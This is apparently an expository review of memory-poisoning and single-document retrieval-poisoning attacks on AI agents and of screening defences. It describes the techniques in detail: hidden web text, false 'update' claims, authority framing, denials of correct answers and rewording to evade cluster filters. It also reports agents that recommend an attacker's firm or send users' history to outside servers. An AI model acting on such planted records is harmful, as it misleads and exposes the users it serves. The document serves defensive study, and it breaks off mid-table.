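# Screening individual documents for adversarial content before they enter an AI agent's memory

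## How an agent writes to memory and how a document can corrupt it

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read web pages, search mail, book travel or run code for a user. The model itself keeps nothing between sessions, so many agents have an *agent memory*, a set of text records that the agent saves and later retrieves into its context (the text the model reads when it produces an answer). A record might hold a user's preference for aisle seats, the outcome of an earlier task or a company's rule about expenses.

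Much of the text that enters an agent's memory comes from sources that neither the user nor the agent's operator controls. *Memory poisoning* means getting false or harmful content into memory so that it affects the agent's later behaviour. A *single-document attack* does this with just one crafted page, email or file. *Write-time screening* is any check that runs before a record becomes part of memory. How much it can catch depends on where it runs, because the text changes several times between the original document and memory.

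### From a web page to a stored record

*Beyond Prompt Injection*, by Syed Hassan Faizan of the security company Forcepoint, illustrates the whole sequence with a hypothetical company assistant that has a browser tool and a memory for travel arrangements. An attacker builds a web page that will rank in searches for emergency travel advice. The page contains ordinary remarks about bad weather and, near the bottom, text that human visitors cannot see. In that text, the attacker presents a firm called ABC Travel Support as the official emergency booking provider, gives a web domain for it, and asks the assistant to recommend the firm from then on.

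The browser tool downloads all of the page's HTML. A second program then strips out the markup and passes on both the hidden and visible text as plain text. This removes the evidence that someone hid a paragraph, which was the most suspicious thing about the page. The model receives a short travel advisory in which the hidden paragraph looks like the rest.

The agent system next selects what to keep. Some models call a memory tool during the conversation. In other systems, a separate process reads the finished session and extracts facts from it. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four routes into memory, ranging from an explicit command to store something to an automatic summary when the context fills up. Each route produces a *candidate record*, the text proposed for storage. In Faizan's example, it is one sentence stating that ABC Travel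 Support is the official emergency booking provider. The *commit* is the step that stores this record in memory and makes it available for retrieval. Dash and colleagues found that agents typically have no validation between the model's decision to write and the commit.

Many memory systems also compute an *embedding* of the record, a list of numbers that represents the text, placed so that texts on similar subjects lie close together. When the user asks something new, the system computes an embedding of the question too and compares it with the stored ones. The usual measure is *cosine similarity*, the closeness of two embeddings measured by the angle between them:

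cos(q, m) = (q · m) / (|q| |m|)

A similarity of 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. For example, if embeddings had only two numbers each (real ones are far longer), a question at (3, 4) and a travel record at (4, 3) would have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. A record about food preferences at (4, −3) would score 0. Top-k retrieval ranks all records by their similarity to the question and places the k highest in the context. The score reflects subject matter, so a false sentence about emergency bookings can score as high as a true one.

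A month after the visit to the page, the user's flight is cancelled and he asks the assistant what to do. The assistant retrieves its record about ABC Travel Support and recommends the attacker's firm.

Faizan calls his accompanying program a concept. It uses fixed text patterns in place of the language model and keyword matching in place of the embeddings, so it gives no success rate. The same sequence does work on a real platform. Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much* (October 2025) describes a travel assistant that researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks built on Amazon Bedrock Agents, a commercial service that summarises each session and stores the summary. Invisible text on a web page altered the summary, and in later sessions the assistant sent the user's conversation history to an outside server. Amazon responded that its prompt-attack filter gives effective protection,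 but the researchers had left the platform's guardrails off, so the demonstration did not test this claim.

### Why the record outlasts an ordinary prompt injection

In a *prompt injection*, an attacker places instructions in text that a model will read, hoping the model will follow them. The instructions work only while they are in the model's context, so the attacker has to deliver them again in each new session. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes an email claiming that the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory may leak one invoice, but an agent that stores the claim as a preference can leak every later invoice, even after the email has left the context.

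The stored record can also look more reliable than its source. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a summariser can turn a tentative claim into an apparent fact. Unless the system keeps a provenance label, a note of where the record came from, the agent can't tell from the stored sentence that its only source was an unknown web page. Bedrock gives the summary more authority by inserting it into the agent's own instructions at the start of later sessions. Developers can set it to retain memory for up to 365 days.

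An assistant may show no sign of a problem until it uses the corrupted memory. The assistant in Unit 42's demonstration answered the user's question about the page normally, because the hidden text targeted the later summary and not the live conversation. The travel record is a *dormant record*, which has no visible effect until a particular situation arises, in this case a cancelled flight. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) found that when a separate model chose which memories to load, it picked poisoned records about the user's preferences and beliefs for 90–95% of related questions and 3–8% of unrelated ones. Testing an infected assistant on a few random tasks will therefore probably not reveal the problem.

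If the agent acts on a poisoned record and then stores an account of the session, the new record carries the same content. Yang and colleagues tracked this in A-MEM, a memory system of linked notes. In about 40% of the later sessions where A-MEM returned poisoned text, at least some of that text came from entries that had acquired it after the original write, so deleting the first record would have left those entries in place.

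However, when Yang and colleagues first filled the memory with about 50 harmless conversations, poisoned text came back less often in all five systems they tested, and in one, Letta, it no longer affected any later task. Old records compete with new ones for space in the context. Even so, Microsoft (2026) reported numerous real attempts to plant lasting product recommendations in assistants' memories, including instructions hidden behind buttons that offer an AI summary of a page.

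### What the attacker can and cannot do

The attacker in these studies is an outsider who controls the content of something the agent will read. He cannot read or edit the memory, change the model or its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), pose as the user, or take part in the later session. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, he can insert his text only once.

The attacker can still read the public documentation of common agents, rehearse on his own copy, and guess what the victim will ask. Pulipaka and colleagues had a model reword the false record, without changing its meaning, until its embedding lay closer to likely future questions. The attacker doesn't need to know what is in the victim's memory to do this. He only needs a plausible idea of what people ask a travel assistant. An attacker who can write directly to the database is a stronger adversary, and no check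 on incoming documents would stop him.

### Stored, retrieved and acted on

Pulipaka and colleagues set out three conditions for success. The false record must enter memory, it must return in a later session, and the model must then behave as the attacker intended. The probability of the whole is a product in which each factor is conditional on the ones before it:

P(success) = P(stored) × P(retrieved | stored) × P(acted on | stored and retrieved)

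If the three values are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the attack succeeds in 12% of cases. A defence that cuts any one of them by 80% lowers this to 2.4%.

Over many sessions, the placement of the check does make a difference. Suppose the user asks ten relevant questions after the attack, and the sessions are independent once the record is in memory. Without a defence, the chance that at least one answer goes wrong is 0.6 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰), about 54%. Stopping four fifths of the records before the commit reduces it to about 11%. A check at retrieval or at the point of action that stops the same share each time it runs reduces it only to about 20%, because a record already in memory can get past the check on any of the ten questions. Assuming independence exaggerates the gap, since a filter that catches a record once will tend to catch it again. But checking before the commit still works better, and this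 is the main argument for spending effort there. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* (August 2026) adds that Forcepoint's proposal to score records for risk makes poisoning harder but does nothing about a record that gets through.

Measured values show how differently real systems fail. Yang and colleagues ran 93 task sequences on each of five memory systems with the model GPT-5.6 Luna, and added one poisoned tool result to the first session of each. These are their figures for attack text that they had not tuned to the system:

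| Memory system | Poison stored (% of runs) | Poison retrieved (% of later sessions) | Acted on when retrieved (%) | Acted on (% of later sessions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.92 | 89.84 | 23.39 | 21.02 |
| Graphiti | 98.39 | 33.43 | 23.21 | 7.76 |
| Letta | 98.92 | 64.88 | 23.59 | 15.30 |
| Mem0 | 60.75 | 56.70 | 13.93 | 7.90 |
| Memora | 97.85 | 86.18 | 23.65 | 20.38 |

The retrieval column covers all later sessions, including those in runs where the poison never reached memory, so it already accounts for the storage rate. The last column is the product of the two columns before it, because multiplying by the storage rate as well would count storage twice.

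Graphiti and Mem0 have nearly the same results for different reasons. Mem0 uses a model to extract facts, which seems to drop the attack text in many runs. Graphiti stores nearly everything but returns only selected relations between entities. In one banking run the researchers inspected, the memory held the attack text word for word, but the query returned facts without it. Both weaknesses in the attack can be overcome. After Yang and colleagues had a model refine the text over repeated trials, Mem0 stored it in 77.42% of runs, and the agent using Letta acted on it in 64.06% of the sessions that retrieved it.

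All this makes published success rates hard to compare. *Attack success rate* is the share of attempts that produce the attacker's intended result, but each study defines that result for itself. Dash and colleagues count only whether the command was written to memory. In their tests on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, plain commands to remember something reached memory 18.25% of the time, and commands that waited for an ordinary reply from the user did so 67.89% of the time. Once stored, the plain commands influenced a later session in 44.23% of cases and the delayed ones in 13.79%. Multiplying the two rates gives similar chances of both reaching memory and influencing a later session, about 8% for plain commands and 9% for delayed ones.

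A success rate that counts only cases where the malicious record was retrieved can overstate how often the whole attack succeeds. Pulipaka and colleagues report that retrieved records led to the intended action in 60–89% of related agent tasks. On such tasks, the complete attack, from storing the record to acting on it, succeeded 3.0% to 66.0% of the time, depending on the model. The low rates are largely because some models seldom store the record. Lin and colleagues cite an attack, InjecMEM, that succeeded in 76.6% of cases where retrieval occurred, but in 35.6% of cases when retrieval was also counted as part of the attack.

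### Screening the document or the record

A check before the commit can examine the document that the agent fetched (*source screening*) or the candidate record that the agent made from it (*record screening*). In Faizan's example, the page contains hidden text, a request to remember and a request to recommend the firm in future, but the sample record contains only a flat statement about a provider. One of his proposed rules adds 30 points of risk for wording that tries to shape future behaviour. The rule matches the page but not the record, because the record contains no such wording.

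Source screening also has a weakness, because it runs before anyone knows what the agent will keep. A long report may contain one bad sentence that the summariser would have dropped, or a cautious sentence that the summariser will turn into a firm and false one. Only the memory record shows what the agent will retrieve in a later session. A screen with access to both the document and the record can check whether the document supports the recorded claim, and on whose authority. This check requires *semantic screening*, which judges what a text says and what it would cause, whereas simpler checks look only at its statistics.

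Faizan's text places the risk check between extraction and storage, but his sample program saves every record first and scores it when retrieving it to answer a question. The false provider is therefore in the memory file even in the defended version, and any other component that reads the file without scoring the records can pick it up.

A screen's *recall* is the share of malicious items it flags, and its *false positive rate* is the share of benign items it flags. If the system blocks every flagged item, a recall of 80% cuts the first factor of the product by four fifths, provided the test set resembles the records that would otherwise have entered memory. A screen can have high recall and still prevent very little if the attacks it catches are clumsy ones that the agent would have ignored anyway.

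Even a low false positive rate can produce mostly false alarms when nearly all records are harmless. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 records and 10 of them are malicious. A screen with 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate flags 8 of the malicious records and about 100 harmless ones. More than nine in ten of the flagged records are then harmless, and the user may have wanted the agent to remember any of them.

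## Attacks that need only one document

Much of the research on poisoned documents was done on question-answering systems rather than agents. In *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), a program searches a document collection for passages related to the user's question and places the best matches in the model's context. Agents retrieve memories in much the same way, so RAG experiments show what a poisoned text can do once it is stored. But the researchers put the text into the collection themselves, so the experiments don't test whether an agent would have stored it.

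### How five documents became one

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) chose a question, picked a wrong answer to it and planted five texts supporting that answer. They wrote one part of each text to make the search return it for the question, and another part to make a model that read only that text give the wrong answer. In the harder version of the test, the attacker could not see the collection, query the model or examine the search system.

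The experiments used 100 questions from each of three public datasets: Natural Questions and HotpotQA, which draw on Wikipedia, and MS-MARCO, which draws on web pages. The collections held between 2.7 and 8.8 million texts. With Google's PaLM 2 as the model, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS-MARCO.

The attacker planted five texts per question, and the system read five passages to answer each one. On Natural Questions, the system retrieved 96% of the planted texts, so on average about 4.8 of the five passages were poisoned and the model had almost nothing true to compare them with. But planting five texts also gives a defender a way to look for the attack, by counting new texts that give the same unusual answer.

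In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) allowed the attacker one text per question. Under that limit, PoisonedRAG succeeded for 52–83% of the questions, depending on the dataset and the model, although they describe it as effective only when the false texts outnumber the correct ones. One reason may be that few of the retrieved passages often support the right answer. When they examined 50 questions from Natural Questions, most had fewer than three such passages among the top five.

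Attacks on agent memory changed in a similar way, except that attackers came to need less access. *MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) describes an attack called AgentPoison, in which the agent retrieves poisoned examples of past tasks when a trigger phrase appears in a later request. Pulipaka and colleagues class it among the attacks that need direct access to the stored text. It also depends on the phrase appearing in someone's request, so it requires a much stronger attacker than an outsider who controls only a web page.

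MINJA, presented in 2025, removed the need for direct access. The attacker sends ordinary queries that lead the agent to write a malicious record, and gradually shortens them until the suspicious wording is gone. According to TechRadar, the reported success rates were above 95% for storing the record and above 70% for the attack across GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B. A later study of health-record agents questioned whether such rates hold in realistic conditions. MINJA still takes several exchanges, and it can work only if the attacker and victim share the same agent memory.

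### What the attacker claims in a single text

*One Shot Dominance* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains why a single false document ought to fail. Models tend to favor answers that several passages support and answers that agree with what they learned in training. A passage that merely repeats the question and asserts an answer also reads unnaturally. Single-document attacks differ mainly in how they handle the first two problems.

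Zhang and colleagues developed CorruptRAG, an attack in which the attacker describes the correct answer as outdated and claims that newer data confirm his own. The majority of passages, which give the correct answer, then fit the attacker's story, because a reader would expect older passages to give the old answer. One version of the attack uses fixed wording. In the other, a language model rewrites the claim as a short passage that reads like factual knowledge, which can also mislead the system on related questions. Both versions succeeded for 84–98% of questions across four OpenAI models and the three datasets.

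Zhang and colleagues then tried adding more correct texts to the context. On Natural Questions, this cut the success rate of single-text PoisonedRAG from 69% to 14%, but the rates for the two versions of CorruptRAG fell only from 97% to 80% and from 95% to 81%. The researchers also asked a language model to pick out malicious texts. It caught 95% of the texts that openly told the model what to answer, and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones. It did worse on CorruptRAG, whose texts only make claims and so contain little that a detector looking for commands could find. There it caught 10% of the malicious texts and wrongly flagged 20% of the harmless ones.

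In AuthChain, by Chang and colleagues, the attacker writes a passage that covers every person, place and relation in the question, so that it looks like a complete answer. The attacker also adds the backing of a suitable institution and a recent date to make the passage seem authoritative. Averaged across six models, the attack succeeded on 87.0% of questions in HotpotQA, 81.5% in MS-MARCO and 77.8% in Natural Questions.

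In a separate experiment, Chang and colleagues isolated the effect of the authority claims. They took 118 questions that GPT-3.5 could answer without any documents, and changed the correct answer in genuine documents to a wrong one. When three quarters of the documents in the context were correct, the altered ones misled GPT-4o 2.5% of the time. Adding institutional backing and dates to the altered documents raised the figure to 46.1%, so neither the correct majority nor the model's own knowledge gave much protection.

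Earlier conversation partly protected the model. When three rounds of related dialogue came before the question, AuthChain's success rate against GPT-3.5 fell from 90% to 61% on HotpotQA. On the other two datasets, it fell from 74% to 54% and from 74% to 57%. Chang and colleagues suspect that the dialogue supplied evidence for the right answer. An agent in the middle of a task often has such context, so success rates measured on isolated questions may overstate the danger.

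*DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) takes the most direct approach. Earlier attackers mostly avoided stating the correct answer, presumably because it might cue what the model learned in training. In DenialRAG the attacker states that answer and explains it away, in at most 100 words. One example concerns the fourth season of the television series *Chicago Fire*, which has 23 episodes. The poisoned passage gives the number as 24 and attributes the lower figure to old summaries that counted a two-part finale as one episode.

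Zhurekbay and colleagues tested which parts of the passage matter by changing one part at a time, on four models. Removing the denial lowered the attack's average success rate by 17.1 percentage points. A single sentence of denial worked nearly as well as the full explanation on two of the three datasets. When the passage kept the denial but didn't name the correct answer, the success rate fell by 6.6 to 11.7 points. With one poisoned passage among twenty, the attack still succeeded for 93% of questions on Mistral-7B and 83% on LLaMA-3.1-8B.

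### How the attacks compare

The same researchers compared DenialRAG with single-text PoisonedRAG, AuthChain, the rewritten version of CorruptRAG and a direct injection, which simply pushes the model towards the wrong answer. These are the average success rates over the three datasets, with no defence in place:

| Model | PoisonedRAG, one text (%) | AuthChain (%) | Direct injection (%) | CorruptRAG (%) | DenialRAG (%) |
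|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 67 | 85 | 49 | 77 | 90 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 53 | 79 | 87 | 72 | 86 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51 | 73 | 87 | 80 | 85 |
| GPT-5-mini | 47 | 60 | 88 | 77 | 74 |
| GPT-4o | 34 | 52 | 45 | 46 | 52 |
| GPT-5.2 | 54 | 63 | 94 | 84 | 69 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 38 | 55 | 79 | 40 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 43 | 44 | 37 | 52 | 52 |

Direct injection, which uses the crudest text, had the highest success rate in 11 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset. DenialRAG had the highest in 7, CorruptRAG in 3 and AuthChain in 1, with two ties. However, crude text is also the kind that the language-model detector in Zhang and colleagues' test caught most easily.

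Newer models are not reliably safer either. GPT-5.2 did worse than the older GPT-4o against all five attacks. Zhurekbay and colleagues found lower average attack success on their four more capable models than on the four cheaper ones, but DenialRAG's success rate fell by about 30 points and CorruptRAG's by only about 12. They suggest that a capable model can compare a flat contradiction with what it learned in training, but can't tell from training alone whether something has changed since. This would explain why a false update remained so effective on GPT-5.5.

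Published success rates differ considerably. On Natural Questions with GPT-4o, Zhang and colleagues report 85% for the rewritten version of CorruptRAG, while Zhurekbay and colleagues report 44%. The second group kept only questions that the system answered correctly without an attack, which makes the attacker's task harder. But this filter can't explain the whole gap. Even if the unattacked system had got 30% of the original questions wrong, as PaLM 2 did in the PoisonedRAG tests, and the attack had succeeded on all of them, its success rate on the rest would still have been (85 − 30)/70, or about 79%. Each group also generated its own attack texts, and the rates may depend on such details.

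All three groups count an attack as successful whenever the wrong answer appears anywhere in the response, even if the response rejects it. When Zou and colleagues read the responses themselves, PoisonedRAG's success rate for GPT-4 on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92%. The overcount could be larger for DenialRAG, whose text encourages the model to discuss both answers.

Zhurekbay and colleagues ran five defences on six of the models. Paraphrase rewords the user's question before the search. InstructRAG tells the model to be sceptical, and TrustRAG removes passages that conflict with others or with the model's knowledge. RobustRAG has the model answer from separate groups of passages and takes a vote. AstuteRAG asks the model to reconcile the passages with what it already knows. Averaged over the six models and three datasets, the attack success rates were:

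| Defence | DenialRAG (%) | CorruptRAG (%) | Direct injection (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 74 | 74 |
| Paraphrase | 67 | 71 | 73 |
| InstructRAG | 47 | 42 | 30 |
| TrustRAG | 44 | 61 | 64 |
| RobustRAG | 18 | 20 | 19 |
| AstuteRAG | 47 | 39 | 26 |

RobustRAG did best, but Zhurekbay and colleagues report only attack success for the defended systems, so it isn't clear how many correct answers were lost by using it. The averages also combine very different results across models. With AstuteRAG in place, DenialRAG succeeded for 8% of questions on GPT-5.2 and for 75–86% on Mistral-7B.

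All five defences start when a user asks a question, after the poisoned text is already in the collection. Some also depend on the model having learned the right answer, which is reasonable for a fact like the number of episodes in a television series. But an agent's memory is mostly for information the model could not have learned in training, such as a user's preferences or the name of a company's travel provider, so the model has no knowledge of its own to check a false record against.

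### From document collections to agent memory

MemoryGraft, an attack by Srivastava and He, plants accounts of tasks that supposedly went well. They targeted DataInterpreter, a data-analysis agent in the MetaGPT framework, running on GPT-4o. The agent keeps a record of each successful task and uses similar records as examples for new work. The attacker supplies a documentation file that mixes ordinary workflows with unsafe ones, such as skipping data checks or uploading results to an outside server, and labels the unsafe ones as validated. When a user later asks for similar work, the agent finds these examples and copies them, even without a trigger phrase.

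Srivastava and He report that a few poisoned records made up a large share of what the agent retrieved for harmless tasks. But the attack depends on the strong assumption that the agent will run program code contained in the file. That code builds the memory store with the poisoned records in it. An attacker whose code the agent will run has something close to write access, even if he never touches the memory directly. A check on the agent's normal memory-writing tool could miss these records, because the code writes them by another route. One document also produces many records, so the attack would look smaller if measured in documents than in records.

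InjecMEM needs only one interaction with the agent. According to Srivastava and He, its text combines an anchor that helps many kinds of search return the record with a command for the model to follow afterwards. PoisonedRAG divides its text in the same way. The anchor seems to fail often, since the success rate falls by more than half when an attack counts as successful only if the record is also retrieved.

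*Sleeper memory poisoning*, by Pulipaka and colleagues, comes closest to the case of an outsider who supplies a single page or file. The attacker adds text to an otherwise normal document so that the assistant stores a false memory about the user, such as that the user prefers a certain brand or always wants exported files sent to a certain address. Pulipaka and colleagues searched for one reusable form of the text that would work with many documents and false memories. They tested it on 700 pairs of documents and memories, with material from 15 sources including news articles, legal filings and code. In 500 pairs, the memory concerned the user's preferences and beliefs or the assistant's manner, and in the other 200 it concerned actions by an agent.

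They measured the three stages separately. For retrieval and later effect, they placed the false memory among harmless ones themselves, so that models which rarely store such memories still had enough cases to study. In the table, each model decides for itself what to store, a separate model selects memories later, and the later task is related to the false memory:

| Model | Preferences and behaviour: stored / retrieved / acted on (%) | Agent actions: stored / retrieved / acted on (%) |
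|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 / 94 / 42 | 97.0 / 98 / 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 / 92 / 54 | 91.5 / 96 / 79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 / 91 / 69 | 6.5 / 94 / 60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 / 90 / 83 | 67.0 / 95 / 89 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 / 91 / 78 | 81.0 / 95 / 82 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2 / 95 / 85 | 88.5 / 95 / 80 |

The models differ little in retrieval but greatly in what they store and what they do with it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored few false memories about agent actions, but acted on them in 60% of related tasks once it had them, so most of its protection came from not storing them. GPT-5.4 stored almost everything, then ignored more than half of the false preferences it retrieved. For preferences and behaviour, the complete attack succeeded in 41.0–73.9% of related conversations, depending on the model, and in at most 1% of unrelated ones.

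Storage also depends on the system around the model and on the wording of the attack. All six models' systems stored fewer false memories when a separate memory manager decided what to keep, and GPT-5.5's rate for agent actions fell from 91.5% to 46.5%. GPT-5.5 also stored fewer false memories when the researchers gave it the kind of setup they used for Claude or Gemini. On GPT-5.4, a simpler attack that put the false memory in an invented user review reached only 3.0% for preferences and behaviour, compared with 99.4% for the text that Pulipaka and colleagues had refined.

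Telling the model not to store memories from outside documents was partly effective. The best set of instructions reduced storage of false preferences and behaviour to 6.2% on Kimi K2.6, but the rate rose back to 64.6% after the researchers refined the attack against those instructions. The same instructions kept the rate at zero on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Evidence outside the laboratory

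Pulipaka and colleagues also tried the attack by hand on the public websites of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi in 22 of 25. However, they chose these cases from attacks that had already succeeded in their tests, so the results show that a working attack carries over to the real product but are little help in estimating how often a new one would work. For comparison, Claude's laboratory rate for false memories about agent actions was 6.5%.

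In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, Cisco researcher Idan Habler describes MemoryTrap, a way to compromise the memory of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. Cisco has disclosed the method, and a fix is in place. Habler says the attacker's influence reached the agent's persistent memory and other places from which it takes trusted instructions. He warns that one poisoned memory can spread to other sessions, other users and the subagents that handle parts of a task. He uses the term *trust laundering* for a related problem, in which untrusted data gets mixed with trusted data and becomes hard to tell apart from it. Researchers developed MemoryTrap, so it is evidence of a real weakness but not of criminal use, and the interview gives no success rate.

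The best evidence of use by outsiders is still Microsoft's report on recommendation poisoning, the planting of product recommendations in assistants' memories. But it covers attempts, which may never change a recommendation. David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at Conscia, says in O'Flaherty's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (November 2026) that he thinks attackers do not yet use memory poisoning broadly and that researchers account for most of the demonstrations.

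The two accounts are compatible if the people now using these attacks are mostly marketers looking for cheap promotion, while thieves still have easier methods. But the small number of known cases is weak evidence of safety, because a user who gets a slightly biased recommendation weeks after visiting a page is unlikely to suspect an attack and even less likely to trace it to that page.

### What the texts have in common

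The more carefully written attack texts read like normal prose. Chang and colleagues measured *perplexity*, a score that is higher when wording is harder for a language model to predict. AuthChain texts averaged 33.4, compared with 381.1 for HijackRAG, an older attack that includes explicit commands. Carefully written texts also stay on topic, because a text has no effect unless a search retrieves it. An attack may use only one text, and many are written as updates, which makes disagreement with older records look normal.

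These attacks differ in most other respects. Direct injection and sleeper memory poisoning try to make the model do something, while CorruptRAG, AuthChain and DenialRAG contain only claims about the world. CorruptRAG and DenialRAG texts include the correct answer, so a checker could notice the conflict, but PoisonedRAG and AuthChain texts don't need to mention it. MemoryGraft supplies a bad procedure, which can be dangerous even if every factual statement in it is true. Some claims, such as how many episodes a series has, might be checked against a reference work, but probably only the user can confirm whether he likes a certain brand. Other attackers may use no persuasive framing, as in the plain false statements that researchers have tested on LongMemEval, a benchmark of long chat histories. They may also spread the claim over several records that each look harmless.

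A real correction can have nearly all the features of a DenialRAG text. If a company changes its emergency travel provider, the announcement will probably name the old firm, explain why staff should stop using it, and cite a department and a date. To tell this announcement from an attack, a screen would have to establish whether the company made the change and whether the sender had the authority to announce it.

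## Detection by counting, clustering and voting

*Volume-based detection* relies on how many suspicious or similar documents arrive or come back from a search, so a defender can put off judging what each text means. An operator might count writes to memory, look for documents that resemble each other too closely, or choose an answer by a vote across documents. These methods can work well against an attacker who plants many texts, but they often have nothing to measure when the attacker plants only one.

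### Counting writes

The simplest alarm counts how many records an agent stores each day. If an agent averages 200 writes a day and each write is independent of the others, the daily count follows a Poisson distribution. Its standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) is the square root of the average, here about 14, so one extra write moves the count by about 0.07 standard deviations.

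An alarm set three standard deviations above the average daily count goes off at about 243 writes, and an attacker who adds one record raises a typical day's count to only 201. The operator could lower the threshold to 207, but then the alarm would go off on about three days in ten without any attack. Real agents are probably harder to monitor because their writes are often related. A user who spends an afternoon planning a holiday may cause dozens of writes, so the daily count will vary more than it would if the writes were independent.

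An attack may not add any writes to memory. In Unit 42's demonstration, the Bedrock assistant already stored a summary of each session. The attacker changed the content of one summary, so the number of summaries stayed the same.

### Grouping similar documents

Cluster filters look for documents with unusually similar embeddings. *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach because attackers tend to generate all their documents for one question from the same instructions, then adjust each one to match that question. The results end up closer to each other than independently written documents would be.

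TrustRAG screens the documents that a search returns for a user's question. Its first stage sorts their embeddings into two groups with the K-means algorithm, which picks two centres, assigns each document to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. TrustRAG treats a very tight group as suspicious, but before removing it, checks how much wording the documents share. A poisoned document and a harmless one usually share little, so low overlap suggests a mixed group, which TrustRAG keeps.

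In the second stage, the language model writes down information about the question from its training, compares this with the remaining documents, discards those that conflict, and selects which source to rely on.

Zhou and colleagues designed the first stage to let a lone poisoned document through, leaving the second stage to deal with it. K-means will either group the document with harmless ones or leave it by itself, and removing a mixed group would discard good evidence. The table shows how often PoisonedRAG succeeded on Natural Questions with Llama-3.1-8B. A poison rate of 20% means one planted document per question. The last column shows RobustRAG, a voting method.

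| Poison rate | No defence (%) | TrustRAG, first stage only (%) | TrustRAG, both stages (%) | RobustRAG (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 73 | 50 | 9 | 27 |
| 40% | 93 | 2 | 1 | 46 |
| 60% | 97 | 3 | 1 | 63 |
| 80% | 98 | 19 | 1 | 75 |
| 100% | 98 | 6 | 2 | 83 |

Clustering was least effective at the lowest poison rate. At a 40% poison rate, it cut the attack's success rate from 93% to 2%, but at 20% the attack still succeeded half the time. The other two datasets show the same pattern: the attack succeeded 47% of the time at the 20% poison rate and between 2% and 18% of the time at higher rates.

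The second stage rescued most of the single-document cases by relying on the model's own knowledge. Llama-3.1-8B could answer 70% of these questions without any documents. In *CamoDocs*, Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested TrustRAG on NeoQA, a set of questions about invented news events that no model could have learned about in training. With no attack, TrustRAG removed 91% of the retrieved documents, and accuracy fell from 29.1% to 5.8%. The model scored 3.3% with no documents. Accuracy never rose above 12.6% across ten settings for how tight a group of documents had to be before TrustRAG removed it. A model could not have learned a user's private preferences in training either.

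*GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) relies on grouping alone, with no further check by the model. It retrieves ten documents instead of the usual five and drops near-copies (those with a cosine similarity of at least 0.98 to a higher-ranked document). It then measures the distance from each remaining document to its nearest neighbour, sorts these distances, and uses the midpoint of the largest gap between consecutive values as the threshold for grouping.

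One GuardRAG example concerns a football award won by the goalkeeper Peter Schmeichel. Five planted passages named the wrong award, and each was 0.32 to 0.36 from its nearest neighbour. The next smallest distance was 0.61, so the threshold was 0.49. GuardRAG starts with every document in its own group and merges the closest groups until no two are within the threshold of each other. The five planted passages formed one group, and every other document stayed in its own group.

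GuardRAG scores each group of three or more documents and removes the one with the highest score:

score = cos(q, μ) × log(n + 1) × 1/(σ + ε)

Here q is the embedding of the question, μ is the centre of the group, n is the number of documents in the group, σ is their average distance from the centre, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A large, tight group that closely matches the question scores highest.

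Jiao and colleagues examined 900 cases, covering three attacks and three datasets, to check whether poisoned documents cluster together. In 896 of them, the poisoned documents were closer to each other on average than to the harmless ones. In 862 cases, the algorithm put all the retrieved poisoned documents into a single group.

This finding can't extend to a single document, which has no within-group distance to measure. A set of n documents has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so five poisoned documents give ten distances to average, and two give only one.

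In the scoring formula, a document alone in its group sits exactly at the centre, so σ is zero and the last factor becomes 1/ε, which is very large. Without the minimum group size of three, GuardRAG would therefore tend to remove isolated documents before real clusters, whether or not they were harmful. Jiao and colleagues set the minimum to limit unnecessary filtering, but it means that a poisoned document always stays if it ends up alone or in a group of two. If a poisoned document lands in a larger group with harmless ones, GuardRAG can remove it, but only by removing the harmless ones too. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that the method weakens when a search returns few poisoned documents.

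GuardRAG cut the success rate of attacks using five planted documents from 77% to 6% on HotpotQA with Llama-2-13B. The rate was 23% when the attacker could test passages against GuardRAG and choose a less similar set.

Harmless documents that agree with each other are also at risk of removal. Jiao and colleagues added paraphrases of correct passages to a collection with no poisoned documents. GuardRAG then removed 35.6% of the harmless documents, and accuracy fell from 90% without the paraphrases to 72% with them. An agent's memory could easily contain such a group, for example if a user has said many times, in different words, that he is a vegetarian.

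### Spreading the documents out

Jung and colleagues' CamoDocs attack shows that even an attacker with many documents can weaken the signal. Each document combines a harmless passage about the question with a passage that supports the wrong answer. The attacker changes words in the harmless passage to push the documents' embeddings apart and leaves the false claim unchanged. In tests against TrustRAG, this step raised the attack's success rate from 11.5% to 28.7%.

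Jung and colleagues compared attacks under seven defences. Query detection removes documents that contain a near-copy of the user's question. Divide-and-Vote has the model answer from each document separately and takes the majority answer. Isolation Forest removes the two of five documents whose embeddings stand out most. The language-model filter judges each document separately, and reranking uses a second model to reorder the search results. These are the success rates on HotpotQA with Llama-3.1-8B:

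| Defence | PoisonedRAG, ten documents (%) | CorruptRAG, one document (%) | CamoDocs, ten documents (%) |
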